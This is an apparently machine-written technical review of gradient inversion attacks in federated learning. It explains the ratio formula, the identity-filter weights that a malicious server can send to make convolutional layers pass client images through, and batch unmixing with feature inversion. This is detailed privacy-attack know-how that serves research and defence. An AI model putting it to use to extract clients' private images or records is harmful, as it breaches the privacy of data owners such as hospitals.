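# Recovering inputs from the gradients of convolutional networks, and the effect of pooling and dropout

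## What a dense layer's gradient reveals, and why convolution hides it

Gradient inversion is the reconstruction of training data from the gradients a neural network produces during training. It is studied in federated learning, where many parties train one model together without sharing their data. A central server sends the current model to the clients. Each client uses its own data to compute a change to the model and returns only that change, and the server combines the changes into the next version. *Inverting Gradients* (Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues, 2020) gives hospital data and text prediction on phones as examples of where federated learning is used. It also quotes an earlier claim that the updates in such a system enhance privacy because they are short-lived and narrowly focused.

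Whether that is so depends partly on the network's layers. In a dense layer, which is a common kind, dividing one part of the gradient by another gives the layer's input exactly. Most image models begin instead with convolutional layers, where the same division gives a blend of values from different places in the image. Researchers disagree about how much this protects the client.

### Networks, gradients and servers

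A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds biases and usually applies an activation function. The most common activation function, ReLU, keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. A loss function measures how far the network's output is from the correct label. The gradient consists of the loss's derivatives with respect to each weight and bias, which give the rate at which the loss changes as that parameter increases. Training moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

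Clients normally average the gradient over a batch of several examples. In the simplest protocol, federated SGD (stochastic gradient descent), the client sends this averaged gradient to the server. In federated averaging, the client takes several training steps locally before sending the updated parameters.

In a dense (fully connected) layer, each output has a separate weight for every input. A convolutional layer instead slides a small set of weights, called a kernel, across the image and computes one output at each position. The outputs from one kernel form a grid called a feature map. Because every position shares the same kernel, the layer needs few parameters. For example, Mu (2023) calculates in *Deep leakage from gradients* that ten kernels of 5 × 5 weights over three colour channels, with 64 × 64 output positions, need 750 weights with sharing and 3,072,000 without it.

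Convolutional networks often also contain pooling layers, which shrink a feature map by replacing each small neighbourhood with one number. Max pooling keeps the largest value and average pooling takes the mean, so a neighbourhood holding 0.2, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.9 becomes 0.9 under max pooling and 0.575 under average pooling. Dropout sets some values to zero during training so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any few of them. The dropout mask, a random pattern of zeros and ones redrawn at each training step, determines which values are kept. Pooling and dropout layers are both lossy, which means that nobody can work out the layer's input from its output alone.

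Attacks also differ in what they assume about the server. A passive server, which much of the literature calls "honest but curious", follows the protocol and only analyses what it receives. Geiping and colleagues allow it to store and process each client's updates separately, but not to change the architecture or send out false parameters. In *Uncovering Privacy Vulnerabilities through Analytical Gradient Inversion Attacks* (Eltaras, Malluhi and colleagues, 2025), the passive server has the architecture, the initial parameters and the gradients, but no prior information about how the clients' data are distributed.

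An active server alters the weights or the architecture so that the returned gradients reveal more. Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues (2021) point out in *When the Curious Abandon Honesty* that the server in ordinary federated learning fully controls the weights it distributes, and that it can send altered weights to a few chosen clients in a few rounds while everyone else trains the real model.

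### The ratio formula

Suppose a dense layer receives the input x and computes z = Wx + b, where W is the table of weights and b the list of biases. The output gradient δ is the derivative of the loss with respect to z, and δᵢ is its entry for neuron i. That neuron multiplies each input by the matching weight in row i of W, then adds the products and its bias. If the weight on the third input rises by a small amount, the neuron's output rises by that amount times the third input, and the loss changes by δᵢ times the change in output. The derivative for that weight is therefore δᵢ times the third input. The bias has no multiplier, so its derivative is δᵢ. For the whole layer, the bias gradient is δ and the weight gradient is δxᵀ, a table with one row for each neuron, where row i is x multiplied by δᵢ.

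The client sends both. Dividing a neuron's weight gradient by its bias gradient cancels δ and leaves x. This is the ratio formula.

If the input has three pixels, x = (0.2, 0.7, 0.5), and a neuron has δ = −0.4, the client's update contains the weight gradient (−0.08, −0.28, −0.20) and the bias gradient −0.4. Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient recovers x. The server can do this without knowing the label, the loss or the weights. A second neuron with δ = 0.1 has the weight gradient (0.02, 0.07, 0.05), which is the same image at another scale. *R-GAP* (Zhu and Blaschko, 2020) notes that this redundancy is useful when the gradients are noisy, since the server can average the copies.

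Boenisch and colleagues use the perceptron, an early and very simple learning algorithm, to explain intuitively why a gradient can contain training data so plainly. When the perceptron misclassifies an input, it adds that input to its weights. A dense layer's update is much the same, except that the input is multiplied by a scaling factor, which can be read from the bias gradient.

Boenisch and colleagues credit the discovery to Phong, Aono and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy-Preserving Deep Learning via Additively Homomorphic Encryption*. Phong and colleagues pointed out that an earlier system for collaborative training could leak local data to an honest-but-curious server. To prevent this, they proposed homomorphic encryption, which lets a server add encrypted gradients without reading them.

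Geiping and colleagues then generalized the result to arbitrary networks and loss functions. A dense layer's gradients determine its input if the layer has a bias and at least one neuron has a non-zero bias gradient, whatever comes before or after the layer in the network. With ReLU, a neuron whose output before activation is negative contributes nothing to the loss, so both of its gradients are zero and the ratio is undefined. But one active neuron with a non-zero δ is enough to recover all of x.

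A layer without a bias is harder to attack because its update contains no separate copy of δ. The server can often get δ another way, so Zhu and Blaschko's statement that removing the bias term disables the attack is true only of the direct division. Suppose a later dense layer has a bias. The ratio formula gives the server that layer's input and its δ. The server then multiplies this δ backwards through the layer's weights, which it knows, to get the derivative of the loss with respect to the layer's input. That input is the previous layer's output, so the server can find the previous layer's δ and divide again. Geiping and colleagues use this argument to prove that a single input to a network of dense layers is always recoverable when one layer has a bias, provided that no layer's output derivatives are all zero.

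Chen and Campbell (2022), in *Analysing Training-Data Leakage from Gradients through Linear Systems and Gradient Matching*, also require the activation function to have a non-zero derivative at the neuron. This matters with ReLU because the loss can have a non-zero derivative with respect to an inactive neuron's output even though δ, the derivative with respect to its pre-activation value, is 0.

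Federated averaging does not remove the leak either, at least for a single example. If the client takes several steps on the same x, the accumulated weight gradient is x times the sum of the successive δ values, and the accumulated bias gradient is that sum. Boenisch and colleagues show that dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient again gives x. This requires the dense layer to be the first layer of the network, so that its input stays fixed while the weights change.

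A batch is a bigger obstacle, because the division then returns a weighted average of the examples' inputs. The *ARES* attack (2026) still starts from this average.

In an image classifier, the dense layers usually come at the end, so the ratio formula returns the features that the earlier layers have computed, not the image itself. Geiping and colleagues compare recovery from the gradient with the older problem of inverting visual representations, in which one tries to rebuild an image from the output of an intermediate layer. They conclude that recovery from the gradient is strictly easier for any classifier that ends in a dense layer, because the server obtains the same features by division and also has the gradients of all the other layers. This shows only that the task is no harder. How much easier it becomes depends on what those other gradients contribute, and in an image model most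 of them come from convolutional layers.

### Why the division fails for a convolutional layer

A very small convolution is enough to show the problem. Let the input be four values in a row, x₁ to x₄, and let the kernel have two weights, w₁ and w₂, and one bias b. The kernel fits in three positions, so the layer has three outputs:

- z₁ = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b
- z₂ = w₁x₂ + w₂x₃ + b
- z₃ = w₁x₃ + w₂x₄ + b

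The three outputs have gradients δ₁, δ₂ and δ₃. Because w₁ contributes to all three outputs, its derivative is the sum δ₁x₁ + δ₂x₂ + δ₃x₃. The derivative for w₂ is δ₁x₂ + δ₂x₃ + δ₃x₄, and for the bias it is δ₁ + δ₂ + δ₃. Dividing the weight gradients by the bias gradient now gives two numbers, each a weighted mix of three neighbouring inputs.

With x = (0.2, 0.7, 0.5, 0.9) and δ = (−0.4, −0.1, −0.3), the weight gradients are −0.30 and −0.60, and the bias gradient is −0.8. Dividing each weight gradient by the bias gradient gives 0.375 and 0.75, neither of which occurs in the input. When the δ values differ in sign, a ratio can fall outside the range of pixel values. With δ = (−0.4, 0.1, 0.2), the first ratio is −0.9, although every input lies between 0 and 1.

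No formula could recover the input from those three numbers alone, even if the server knew exactly that δ = (−0.4, −0.1, −0.3). The server would have two equations for four unknown input values, and (0.425, 0.7, 0.2, 1.0) satisfies both as well as the true input does. Having fewer independent equations than unknowns is called rank deficiency. In a real attack, the server does not know δ either and has to get it from later layers.

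An exception occurs when only one position has a non-zero δ. Each sum then has a single term, and the ratio equals the input patch under the kernel at that position. For example, with δ = (0, −0.4, 0), the server would recover x₂ and x₃ exactly but learn nothing about x₁ and x₄ from this layer.

All of this happens because the convolution shares its weights. The same convolution can be written as multiplication by a matrix with rows (w₁, w₂, 0, 0), (0, w₁, w₂, 0) and (0, 0, w₁, w₂), which looks like a dense layer with some weights fixed at zero. If the client reported a separate derivative for every entry and a separate bias derivative for every row, the ratio formula would work row by row and return the whole input. But the client reports only one derivative for w₁, summed over its three appearances, and likewise for w₂ and b.

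Zhu and Blaschko call these aggregated gradients, and they raise the point against parallel work by Fan and colleagues (2020), which had treated convolutional and dense networks as equivalent. Chen and Campbell agree with Zhu and Blaschko. They say that a dense layer has a closed-form solution essentially because it shares no weights, and that rewriting a convolution as one large matrix does not remove the sharing.

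The shortage of equations grows quickly with the size of the image. Each weight gradient gives one equation about the layer's input, and Zhu and Blaschko observe that a dense layer always has enough of them. Mu's convolutional example has 750 weight gradients, while a 64 × 64 colour image has 12,288 values. Mu argues that the dense-layer result does not carry over to convolution for this reason. Eltaras and colleagues report that analytic methods, which recover the input by formula or by solving equations, become much less effective on convolutional layers.

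### Displaced or removed

A convolutional network's gradient can still leak its input. Image classifiers rarely start with a dense layer, so Geiping and colleagues used gradient matching instead of closed formulas to recover the pixels. The server begins with a random image, computes the gradient that image would have produced, and adjusts the image step by step until its gradient resembles the client's. Earlier methods minimised the squared distance between the two gradients, but Geiping and colleagues compared only their directions and added a mild preference for smooth images.

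They tested both methods on 100 small photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection and scored the results by peak signal-to-noise ratio, which is higher when the copy is closer to the original. On a trained ResNet, a widely used type of deep convolutional network, their method averaged 13.95 decibels and the older one 6.90. On a shallow untrained network with smooth activations, the older method averaged 46.25 and theirs 18.00. They also recovered recognisable ImageNet-size photographs from the gradients of a trained 152-layer network, although they recovered almost nothing usable of one picture, a black swan.

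A passive server can therefore recover at least some images from convolutional gradients, but only approximately, and the quality varies a good deal from image to image. The ratio formula recovers inputs exactly when its conditions hold, so several groups have looked for a way to achieve the same exactness with convolutional networks.

Their work supports the view that convolution moves the leak without removing it. An active server can set the convolutional weights so that those layers pass the image unchanged to the first dense layer, as Boenisch and colleagues do. An attacker can also recover the feature map that enters the dense layer and then search for an image that would produce it. *Cutting Through Privacy* (Diana, Nusser and colleagues, 2025) traces this approach to two papers from 2023. *R-CONV* (2024) starts from the dense layer and then solves the convolutional gradients for their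 input. The server needs only one of these methods to work on the network that the client trains.

The opposing view is that lossy layers limit recovery. A network that pools its feature maps and drops a random part of them discards information before the first dense layer, so dividing that layer's gradients cannot recover it. Diana and colleagues write in passing, while surveying earlier attacks, that pooling and dropout can disrupt the structure of the gradient and make recovery less effective. Their remark concerns networks whose convolutional layers the server has set to pass the image through. Zhu and Blaschko report more generally that small changes to an architecture, chosen to leave the attacker with too few equations, made a network more secure without any loss of accuracy.

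The two sides can agree that a lossy layer destroys information in the forward pass, but they disagree about what the server still has. The client also sends gradients for the convolutional layers in front of a pooling layer, and these are computed from the image before anything shrinks it. A dropout mask, meanwhile, changes at every training step. Chen and Campbell leave pooling out of their networks for simplicity and comment that average pooling can itself count as a convolution. If so, average pooling adds one more set of linear equations to the server's problem, and whether the client is safe depends on how many independent equations are left.

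## Turning convolutional layers into identity maps

An active server can avoid the shortage of equations by choosing weights that make each convolutional layer an identity map, meaning that its output equals its input. The first dense layer then receives the image itself, and the ratio formula recovers it from that layer's gradients. Boenisch and colleagues describe this construction in an appendix to their paper.

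The earlier example was a convolution with two weights and four inputs, whose first output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b. If the server sets w₁ to 1 and both w₂ and b to 0, the outputs are x₁, x₂ and x₃. The kernel fits in only three positions, so x₄ is missing. Padding the input with a zero after x₄ adds a fourth position, whose output is x₄. If x = (0.2, 0.7, 0.5, 0.9), a dense layer placed next receives these four numbers. If one of its neurons has δ = −0.4, the client's update contains that neuron's weight gradient, (−0.08, −0.28, −0.20, −0.36), and its bias gradient, −0.4. Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient gives x.

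The convolutional layer's own gradients still mix neighbouring inputs, as they would with any other weights, but the server does not need them.

### A filter that copies its input

In an image network, the kernel is a small square, often 3 × 3. To turn a 3 × 3 kernel into an identity filter, the server sets the centre weight to one and the other eight weights and the bias to zero. At each position, the layer multiplies the nine pixels under the kernel by these weights and adds the products, so the sum equals the centre pixel's value.

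The layer must also have a stride of one, meaning that the kernel moves one pixel at a time, so that each pixel is at the kernel's centre once. It must pad the image with a border of zeros. Without padding, a 3 × 3 kernel fits into a 32 × 32 image at only 30 × 30 positions, and the outermost ring of 124 pixels never reaches the centre. With padding, a kernel centred on a corner pixel covers four real pixels and five zeros, but the zeros do not affect the output because only the kernel's central weight is nonzero.

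A second layer with the same weights copies the first layer's output, so the number of convolutional layers doesn't matter as long as nothing between them changes the values.

The activation function could still change the values passing through the network, since ReLU turns negative values into zero. Boenisch and colleagues work with inputs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, as pixel values usually are after division by 255, and ReLU leaves such numbers unchanged. Many training programs also subtract the average pixel value, which makes the darker pixels negative, and ReLU would then set those pixels to zero. A server that also controls the biases can easily prevent this. A bias of 1 in the first layer makes every value above −1 positive, and the server can subtract the 1 from what it recovers.

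Colour images need one filter per channel. A filter in a convolutional layer covers all the input's channels at once, so a 3 × 3 filter on a red, green and blue image has 27 weights, and the layer adds up the products from all three colours. If the server used one filter with a 1 at the centre of each colour, a pixel with the values 0.2, 0.7 and 0.5 would come out as 1.4, and so would a pixel with 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4, so the server couldn't tell them apart. It therefore uses three filters, each with a 1 at the centre of a different colour and 0 for the other 26 weights, which copy the red, green and blue channels into separate feature maps. *LOKI* (Zhao, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) independently describes the same construction and calls the three filters an identity mapping set.

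Real layers have far more than three filters. In Zhao and colleagues' example of a layer with 256, the other 253 contribute nothing to the copy. In earlier convolutional layers these extra filters are harmless, because the next layer's identity filters give their maps zero weight. In the last convolutional layer they do matter, because the dense layer that follows takes in every map.

For a single image, the extra maps from unused filters would not prevent recovery, because the ratio formula returns the dense layer's whole input and the server could keep only the three maps it needs. But the extra maps also enter the sum that determines whether each dense neuron is active. Boenisch and colleagues want to control that sum because their method for batches relies on trap weights, which are dense-layer weights chosen so that few images activate any one neuron. The server therefore makes the unused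 filters output zero. Zhao and colleagues mention several ways to do this, such as setting a filter's weights to zero or giving it a large negative bias so that its output after ReLU is zero.

Boenisch and colleagues also discuss whether a client could detect weights altered in this way.

### Layers that shrink the image

Many convolutional layers use a stride larger than one, which makes each feature map smaller than the layer's input. An identity filter with stride two would copy only every second pixel in every second row and lose three quarters of the image. Boenisch and colleagues avoid this loss by dividing the pixels among several maps.

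For a stride of w, the server uses w² filters of size w × w. Each filter has a 1 in a different position and zeros elsewhere. Because the filter size equals the stride, the filters cover the image in blocks that do not overlap. One filter copies the top-left pixel of every block, another copies the pixel to its right, and so on for every pixel in the block. Each output map has 1/w² as many values as the input, but there are w² maps, so the total number of values stays the same.

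Consider a 4 × 4 image with its pixels numbered from 1 to 16, row by row. With w = 2, the kernel has four positions, and four filters produce four maps.

| Position of the one in the 2 × 2 filter | First row of the map | Second row of the map |
|---|---|---|
| Top left | 1, 3 | 9, 11 |
| Top right | 2, 4 | 10, 12 |
| Bottom left | 5, 7 | 13, 15 |
| Bottom right | 6, 8 | 14, 16 |

Every pixel appears exactly once. Each map looks like a coarse copy of the image, shifted by one pixel from its neighbours. The server knows which filter produced which map, so after applying the ratio formula it only has to put the sixteen values back in place.

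A colour image needs a set of these filters for each channel, or 3w² in total, which is 12 for a stride of two. If a later layer halves the maps again, each of the 12 maps needs four filters, making 48. The kernel can be larger than the stride. A 3 × 3 kernel with stride two has nine positions for the weight of 1, and four that form a 2 × 2 square are enough. If the kernel is smaller than the stride, however, some pixels are lost whatever the weights. A 1 × 1 kernel with stride two misses three out of every four pixels.

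Fowl, Geiping and colleagues (2021), in *Robbing the Fed*, had much the same idea at about the same time. They insert a malicious dense layer into a network and show that it need not come first. In a ResNet-18, they set the preceding layers to near-identity maps and left the network's downsampling in place. For simplicity, they used only the first three channels of each layer and set the others to zero, so the dense layer received a reduced copy of the image. Even this copy, once enlarged, revealed enough to breach the user's privacy. They add that using the remaining channels to carry offset pixels, as the size-reducing filters do, would raise the resolution in proportion to the number of channels.

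### Skip connections

In a ResNet, the image can also pass through skip connections. The layers are grouped into blocks, and each block has a skip connection that adds the block's input, x, to the output of its convolutional layers, F(x). The sum, F(x) + x, usually then goes through a ReLU. ResNets were designed this way to make very deep networks easier to train.

Boenisch and colleagues use the skip connections to carry the input through a ResNet20. When the convolutional layers in a block output zero, the skip connection adds the block's input x to zero, and ReLU does not change the result because pixel values are not negative. The block therefore needs no identity filters. If both of its convolutional layers had identity filters, the sum would be x + x, and every block would double the brightness of the image.

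A ResNet starts with an ordinary convolutional layer that has no skip connection, so the server still has to use identity filters there to place the three colours in three of the layer's maps. Some blocks also halve the height and width of the maps, so their skip connections have to shrink the input too. If a skip connection does this by taking every second pixel in each direction, it keeps one pixel in four, and the block's convolutional layers have to carry the other three with size-reducing filters. If they don't, the server gets a smaller picture, as in Fowl and colleagues' ResNet-18.

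### How much room the image needs

Boenisch and colleagues say that the construction needs layers with at least as many parameters as the input has features, but a convolutional layer with fewer parameters can also copy its input. The layer from Mu's calculation, described earlier, has ten kernels with 750 weights in total, while its input has 12,288 values. If the layer pads the image, three of these kernels can copy all of it, each with a single weight of 1 at the centre and zeros elsewhere.

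A layer can also have many parameters and still fail to pass on the image because its output is too small. Suppose that 512 maps of 8 × 8 values enter a convolutional layer, and that 48 of them hold a 32 × 32 colour image of 3,072 values. If the layer has only four 3 × 3 filters, it has 18,432 weights, six times the number of values in the image. But its output is four 8 × 8 maps, or 256 values, which is too few to hold the image.

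To preserve the input, a convolutional layer needs enough output values. Counting weights greatly understates how much the layer can carry, because a filter can reuse one weight at thousands of positions. Every layer up to the first dense one must have enough output values, since information lost at a narrow layer does not return when the network widens again. Fowl and colleagues' remark about offset pixels fits a count of output values better than a count of parameters, because each extra channel adds a fixed number of output values.

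The convolutional network that Boenisch and colleagues describe has many more filters than it needs to carry the image to the dense layer. It has 512 filters before that layer, and padding keeps each feature map the same size as the image. For a 32 × 32 image from CIFAR-10, the dense layer receives 512 × 32 × 32 = 524,288 values. The image fills 3,072 of them, which is three of the 512 maps, or about 0.6%. The other 509 maps are all zeros, and so are the gradients of the weights that multiply them.

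Networks for large photographs can pass a smaller share of the image to a dense layer. A standard ResNet-18 reduces a 224 × 224 colour image, which has 150,528 values, to 512 maps of 7 × 7, which have 25,088. A dense layer after these maps could receive at most a sixth of the image's values, even if every channel carried different pixels. If only three channels carried pixels, it would receive 147 values. An attacker who wants the full image has to place the dense layer earlier, unless the client is training a network that shrinks its maps less.

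Parameters do matter in the dense layer, because the update stores the image there. Zhao and colleagues point out that a model needs at least 3,072 weights to hold one 32 × 32 colour image in its gradient, and therefore 3,072,000 to hold a thousand. Any dense neuron automatically meets the first requirement, since it has a separate weight for every value that enters the layer. The condition in Boenisch and colleagues' appendix makes sense as a statement about this layer, but it is wrong for the convolutional layers before it.

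The same distinction applies to Mu's argument that a convolutional layer supplies too few equations. His 750 weight gradients cannot determine 12,288 pixel values. With identity filters, however, a single neuron in the next dense layer supplies one weight gradient per pixel and a bias gradient to divide by, so the weight sharing that hides the image from a passive server no longer protects it.

### Several local epochs

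So far the client has computed one gradient at the weights it received. In federated averaging, the client takes several training steps before it reports back, so the filters stop being identity maps.

A dense layer at the front of the network does not have this problem, since its input stays fixed. An identity filter passes that same input to a dense layer behind it only at the start of training, because the convolutional weights are trainable too. The gradient of a zero weight is a sum of products of δ values and inputs, like that of any other weight in the layer, so training will generally move the weight away from zero.

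In the four-value example, suppose the kernel is (1, 0), the bias is 0 and the output gradients are (−0.4, −0.1, −0.3, 0). The gradients of the two weights are then −0.30 and −0.60, and the bias gradient is −0.8. With a learning rate of 0.1, each parameter moves by a tenth of its gradient, so the kernel becomes (1.03, 0.06) and the bias 0.08. At the next step, the dense layer receives (0.328, 0.831, 0.649, 1.007) instead of (0.2, 0.7, 0.5, 0.9). Each value is slightly too large and contains a little of its right-hand neighbour.

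The client's update sums the gradients from all steps, so the ratio formula returns a weighted average of the original and the altered inputs. If a dense neuron has δ = −0.4 at the first step and −0.2 at the second, the server recovers the first pixel as about 0.243 instead of 0.2. In a colour image, the filters also start to mix the three channels. With several convolutional layers, each layer adds such an error, and each further step changes the weights again.

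Zhao and colleagues report that such changes in the kernels can keep images from passing through correctly, so the server recovers fewer images and the copies are of lower quality.

To reduce the drift, they replace the one at the centre of each identity filter with a larger number and divide the dense layer's weights by that number, so that each dense neuron computes the same value as before. The smaller dense weights reduce the derivative that reaches the convolutional layer, so the filter's zeros change less, and the larger centre weight makes any remaining change relatively smaller. In the small example, a factor of ten would reduce the unwanted second weight from 0.06 to 0.006 and raise the centre from about 1 to about 10, so the neighbour's share of the output would fall about a hundredfold.

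They tested this on CIFAR-100 with clients that took eight local steps of eight images each. With a factor of 1, which leaves the identity filters as they were, the attack leaked 72.59% of the images. The share rose with the factor to a peak of 85.47% at a factor of 500. Steadier filters account for only part of this gain. A large factor also makes the dense weights change more relative to their size, so an image in a later step is less likely to activate a neuron that an earlier image used. Zhao and colleagues regard this second effect as an important advantage of the method, but we can't tell from the two percentages how much each effect contributes.

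Zhao and colleagues also tested the attack with five local epochs, or passes through the client's data. With 100 clients, a factor of 100 and a learning rate of 0.0001, it leaked 5,290 of 6,400 CIFAR-100 images. Zhao and colleagues count an image as leaked if no other image activated the same neuron and the copy scores above 0.5 on SSIM, a similarity measure on which identical images score 1. Such a copy need not match the original pixel for pixel, but it can be good enough to recognise a face or a document. With several local epochs, the attack therefore loses the exactness that made the identity filters attractive, but a client that relies on those epochs for privacy may still leak most of its images.

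## Recovering the feature map before the first dense layer, then the image

A passive server cannot turn the convolutional layers into identity maps, because it has to send out the weights that training produced. But it can use the ratio formula, which holds for a dense layer at any depth and with any weights. For a single image, the formula gives the server the exact input to the first dense layer. This input is the last set of feature maps, flattened into a list of numbers that many papers call an embedding. The server then has to find an image that the convolutional layers map to this embedding.

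VGG-16, a network with thirteen convolutional and three dense layers, shrinks a 224 × 224 colour image as much as the ResNet-18 described earlier, so its first dense layer receives 25,088 values. The server knows the order in which the network flattens the maps, so it can put every value back in its place and recover the embedding exactly. It usually can't recover the image exactly, because the image has six pixel values for every feature, so many different images lead to the same embedding. Even with a perfect search, the server could not tell from the features alone which of these images the client used.

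This limits what follows from the earlier claim that recovery from the gradient is strictly easier than inverting a visual representation. Geiping and colleagues themselves describe the older problem as finding a plausible image. They say the output of an intermediate layer can reveal the general composition and dominant colours, but some layers yield only similar images unless the network's design makes it largely invertible. Recovery from the gradient can therefore be easier than inverting a representation and still not produce the original image.

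### Searching for an image or training a decoder

Feature inversion reconstructs an image from its features. It relies on the server's access to the network, which lets the server compute the features of any image and compare them with the features it recovered.

The server can search for the image as in gradient matching, but compare features instead of gradients. Mahendran and Vedaldi published a version in 2015 that minimises the squared distance between the candidate image's features and the target features. Since many images match equally well, the search also needs an image prior, which penalises images that look unnatural. A common choice is to penalise total variation, the average difference between neighbouring pixels, which favours smooth images.

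In *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015) trained a second network, a decoder, to turn features back into images. The decoder learns from images paired with their features by minimising the squared error in the pixels. The best possible decoder by this measure returns the average of all natural images that could have produced the features, weighted by how likely each one is. This average is blurred where those images differ, so the blur is a rough measure of what the features leave undetermined. The decoder is slow to train but then needs about 5 milliseconds per image, compared with 6 seconds for Mahendran and Vedaldi's search.

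They applied this to AlexNet, an image classifier with five convolutional and three dense layers, and trained a separate decoder for each layer. Reconstructions from the convolutional layers looked very similar to the input but lost fine detail with depth. The error roughly doubled between the fifth convolutional layer and the first dense layer. Even from the last dense layer, the decoder got the colours and the rough position of large objects right, though the images were blurry. Mahendran and Vedaldi's search gave sharper images, but from the higher layers it lost colour and position completely.

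The ratio formula gives the server the input of the first dense layer, which comes before that drop. In AlexNet, this input is the pooled output of the fifth convolutional layer, 256 maps of 6 × 6. The large loss occurs when the dense layer turns these 9,216 values into 4,096.

Dosovitskiy and Brox also trained AlexNet's own weights together with the decoder's, so that the two networks learned to copy images. They could then reconstruct the input almost perfectly from the fifth convolutional layer, with the same number of features as before. Much of the detail missing by that layer in the ordinary AlexNet must therefore be lost because of its training for classification, which only rewards keeping details that help to name the object. A passive server can't avoid this loss, but an active server can send weights that preserve more of the image.

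A realistic reconstruction can also be wrong. Dosovitskiy and Brox tested decoders on hand-designed features computed from grey versions of photographs, so the features contained no colour. The decoder had learned what photographs usually look like, and it coloured sky, sea, grass and trees correctly quite often, but it left some people grey and occasionally chose the wrong colour. Geiping and colleagues saw something similar when they used gradient matching on trained networks. The reconstructions drifted towards typical features of the class, and one bird came out with bluer feathers than it had. Someone who sees only the reconstruction can't tell which details came from the client's image.

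An attacker using a decoder also needs training images similar to the client's, which a server may not have if the clients are hospitals or banks. In addition, the decoder is trained for one set of weights, while the weights in federated learning change every round. A search with a smoothness penalty needs no training images and works with whatever weights the server sent.

### Unmixing the embeddings of a batch

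So far the client has sent the gradient of one image. With a batch, each neuron's ratio blends the embeddings of all the images, so a search for an image with those blended features would not return any of the client's images.

In *Cocktail Party Attack*, Kariyappa, Guo and colleagues (2022) separate the embeddings before trying to invert them. The name comes from a signal-processing problem in which several microphones record several people talking at once at a party. Each recording contains all the voices at different volumes, and the task is to recover each voice without knowing the volumes. In a dense layer, the embeddings correspond to the voices and the neurons to the microphones. Each neuron's weight gradient is the sum of the batch's embeddings, each multiplied by that neuron's δ for the image and divided by the batch size. The δ values differ from neuron to neuron, so each neuron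 provides a different mixture.

Consider two images whose embeddings have four features each. Suppose neuron A has δ = −0.4 for the first image and 0.2 for the second, and neuron B has δ = 0.2 for both.

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding of the first image | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Embedding of the second image | 0.5 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Weight gradient of neuron A | 0.05 | −0.12 | 0.08 | −0.18 |
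| Weight gradient of neuron B | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| B minus A | 0 | 0.18 | 0 | 0.27 |
| A plus twice B | 0.15 | 0 | 0.24 | 0 |

The server has only the two weight gradients. Subtracting A from B gives 0.3 times the first embedding, and adding 2B to A gives 0.3 times the second. The difficulty is finding these combinations without knowing any δ.

Kariyappa and colleagues do this with independent component analysis, a standard method for such problems. The server starts with an unmixing matrix of random numbers, in which each row is a guess at the unknown combination for one image in the batch. Multiplying the matrix by the gradients gives a set of candidate embeddings. The server then adjusts the matrix until the candidates have the properties real embeddings should have.

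One such property is a distribution of values that is far from a bell curve. The method favours candidates with this property because a sum of independent signals tends to be closer to a bell curve than the signals themselves. It also penalises rows of the matrix that resemble each other. In tests on a purely dense network, removing this penalty worsened the results most, because the search found the same image several times.

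The remaining conditions come from ReLU, which leaves an embedding with many zeros and no negative numbers. A sparsity regulariser penalises the sum of a candidate's absolute values, which favours candidates with many zeros. This helps distinguish embeddings from mixtures, as in the table, where each embedding has two zeros and neither mixture has any. Independent component analysis can return a signal with its sign reversed, so another penalty applies only to candidates with both positive and negative values.

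The method does not recover an embedding's overall scale, as the factor of 0.3 in the example shows. This does not affect the next step, feature inversion, which compares only directions. For each embedding, the server searches for an image whose features have the highest cosine similarity to it, with a total variation penalty to keep the image smooth. Cosine similarity is 1 when one list of numbers is a positive multiple of the other. An optional term also compares the gradient of the reconstructed images with the gradient the client sent.

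Unmixing is a much smaller search than gradient matching. For a batch of 64 images of 64 × 64 pixels, the unmixing matrix has 64 × 64 = 4,096 unknowns, while gradient matching has to find 786,432 pixel values at once. The matrix doesn't grow with image size. Feature inversion still has to search over pixels, but it can treat the images one by one.

### Nearly exact embeddings and approximate pictures

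Kariyappa and colleagues tested the full attack on a VGG-16 pretrained on ImageNet, using five batches at each batch size. They scored the recovered images by LPIPS, which measures how different two images look, with 0 meaning identical. They compared the attack with Geiping and colleagues' version of gradient matching.

| Batch size | Gradient matching | Unmixing and feature inversion | Both combined |
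|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.536 | 0.483 | 0.392 |
| 64 | 0.594 | 0.493 | 0.430 |
| 128 | 0.609 | 0.479 | 0.423 |
| 256 | 0.652 | 0.495 | 0.469 |
| 512 | out of memory | 0.507 | out of memory |
| 1,024 | out of memory | 0.509 | out of memory |

The attack recovered the embeddings almost perfectly, with cosine similarity to the true ones close to 1 in most cases and only slightly lower for larger batches. The reconstructed images were far from perfect even in the smallest batches, and their score hardly changed between batches of 32 and 1,024 images. Most of the remaining error must therefore come from inverting the convolutional layers rather than separating the batch. For comparison, the attack scored 0.217 on a batch of 64 small photographs from Tiny-ImageNet when the network was small and its first layer was dense, so that unmixing returned the images directly.

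The combined attack, which adds the gradient to the feature search, lowered the score from 0.483 to 0.392 at a batch size of 32. The other layers' gradients therefore contain usable information that the features lack, which helps to answer the question left open by Geiping and colleagues' claim. The improvement was much smaller at a batch size of 256, which is consistent with the convolutional gradients being sums over the whole batch. Eltaras and colleagues use these gradients more directly for a single image, by working back from the dense layer through the convolutional layers one at a time.

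The attack needs at least as many neurons in the dense layer as images in the batch, because each neuron supplies one mixture. VGG-16 has 4,096 neurons in its first dense layer, more than a batch of 1,024 requires, but with a narrow dense layer the attack would fail at much smaller batch sizes. Kariyappa and colleagues also expect small embeddings to make feature inversion harder, unless the attacker knows what kind of images the clients have.

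Noise in the gradients also weakens the attack. On the small dense network with a batch of 8, its score worsened from 0.082 without noise to 0.474 when Kariyappa and colleagues scaled the gradient to length 1 and added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.0001. Gradient matching did slightly better with the same noise, scoring 0.426.

Several local training steps pose a different problem because they change the convolutional weights and therefore the embeddings. In the published version of *Cocktail Party Attack*, Kariyappa, Guo and colleagues (2023) tested federated averaging on VGG-16 with the convolutional layers frozen. The attack scored between 0.41 and 0.448 for 16 to 128 images, and gradient matching scored between 0.598 and 0.639. Clients train this way when they adapt an existing model to a new task, but the result does not apply to clients that update every layer.

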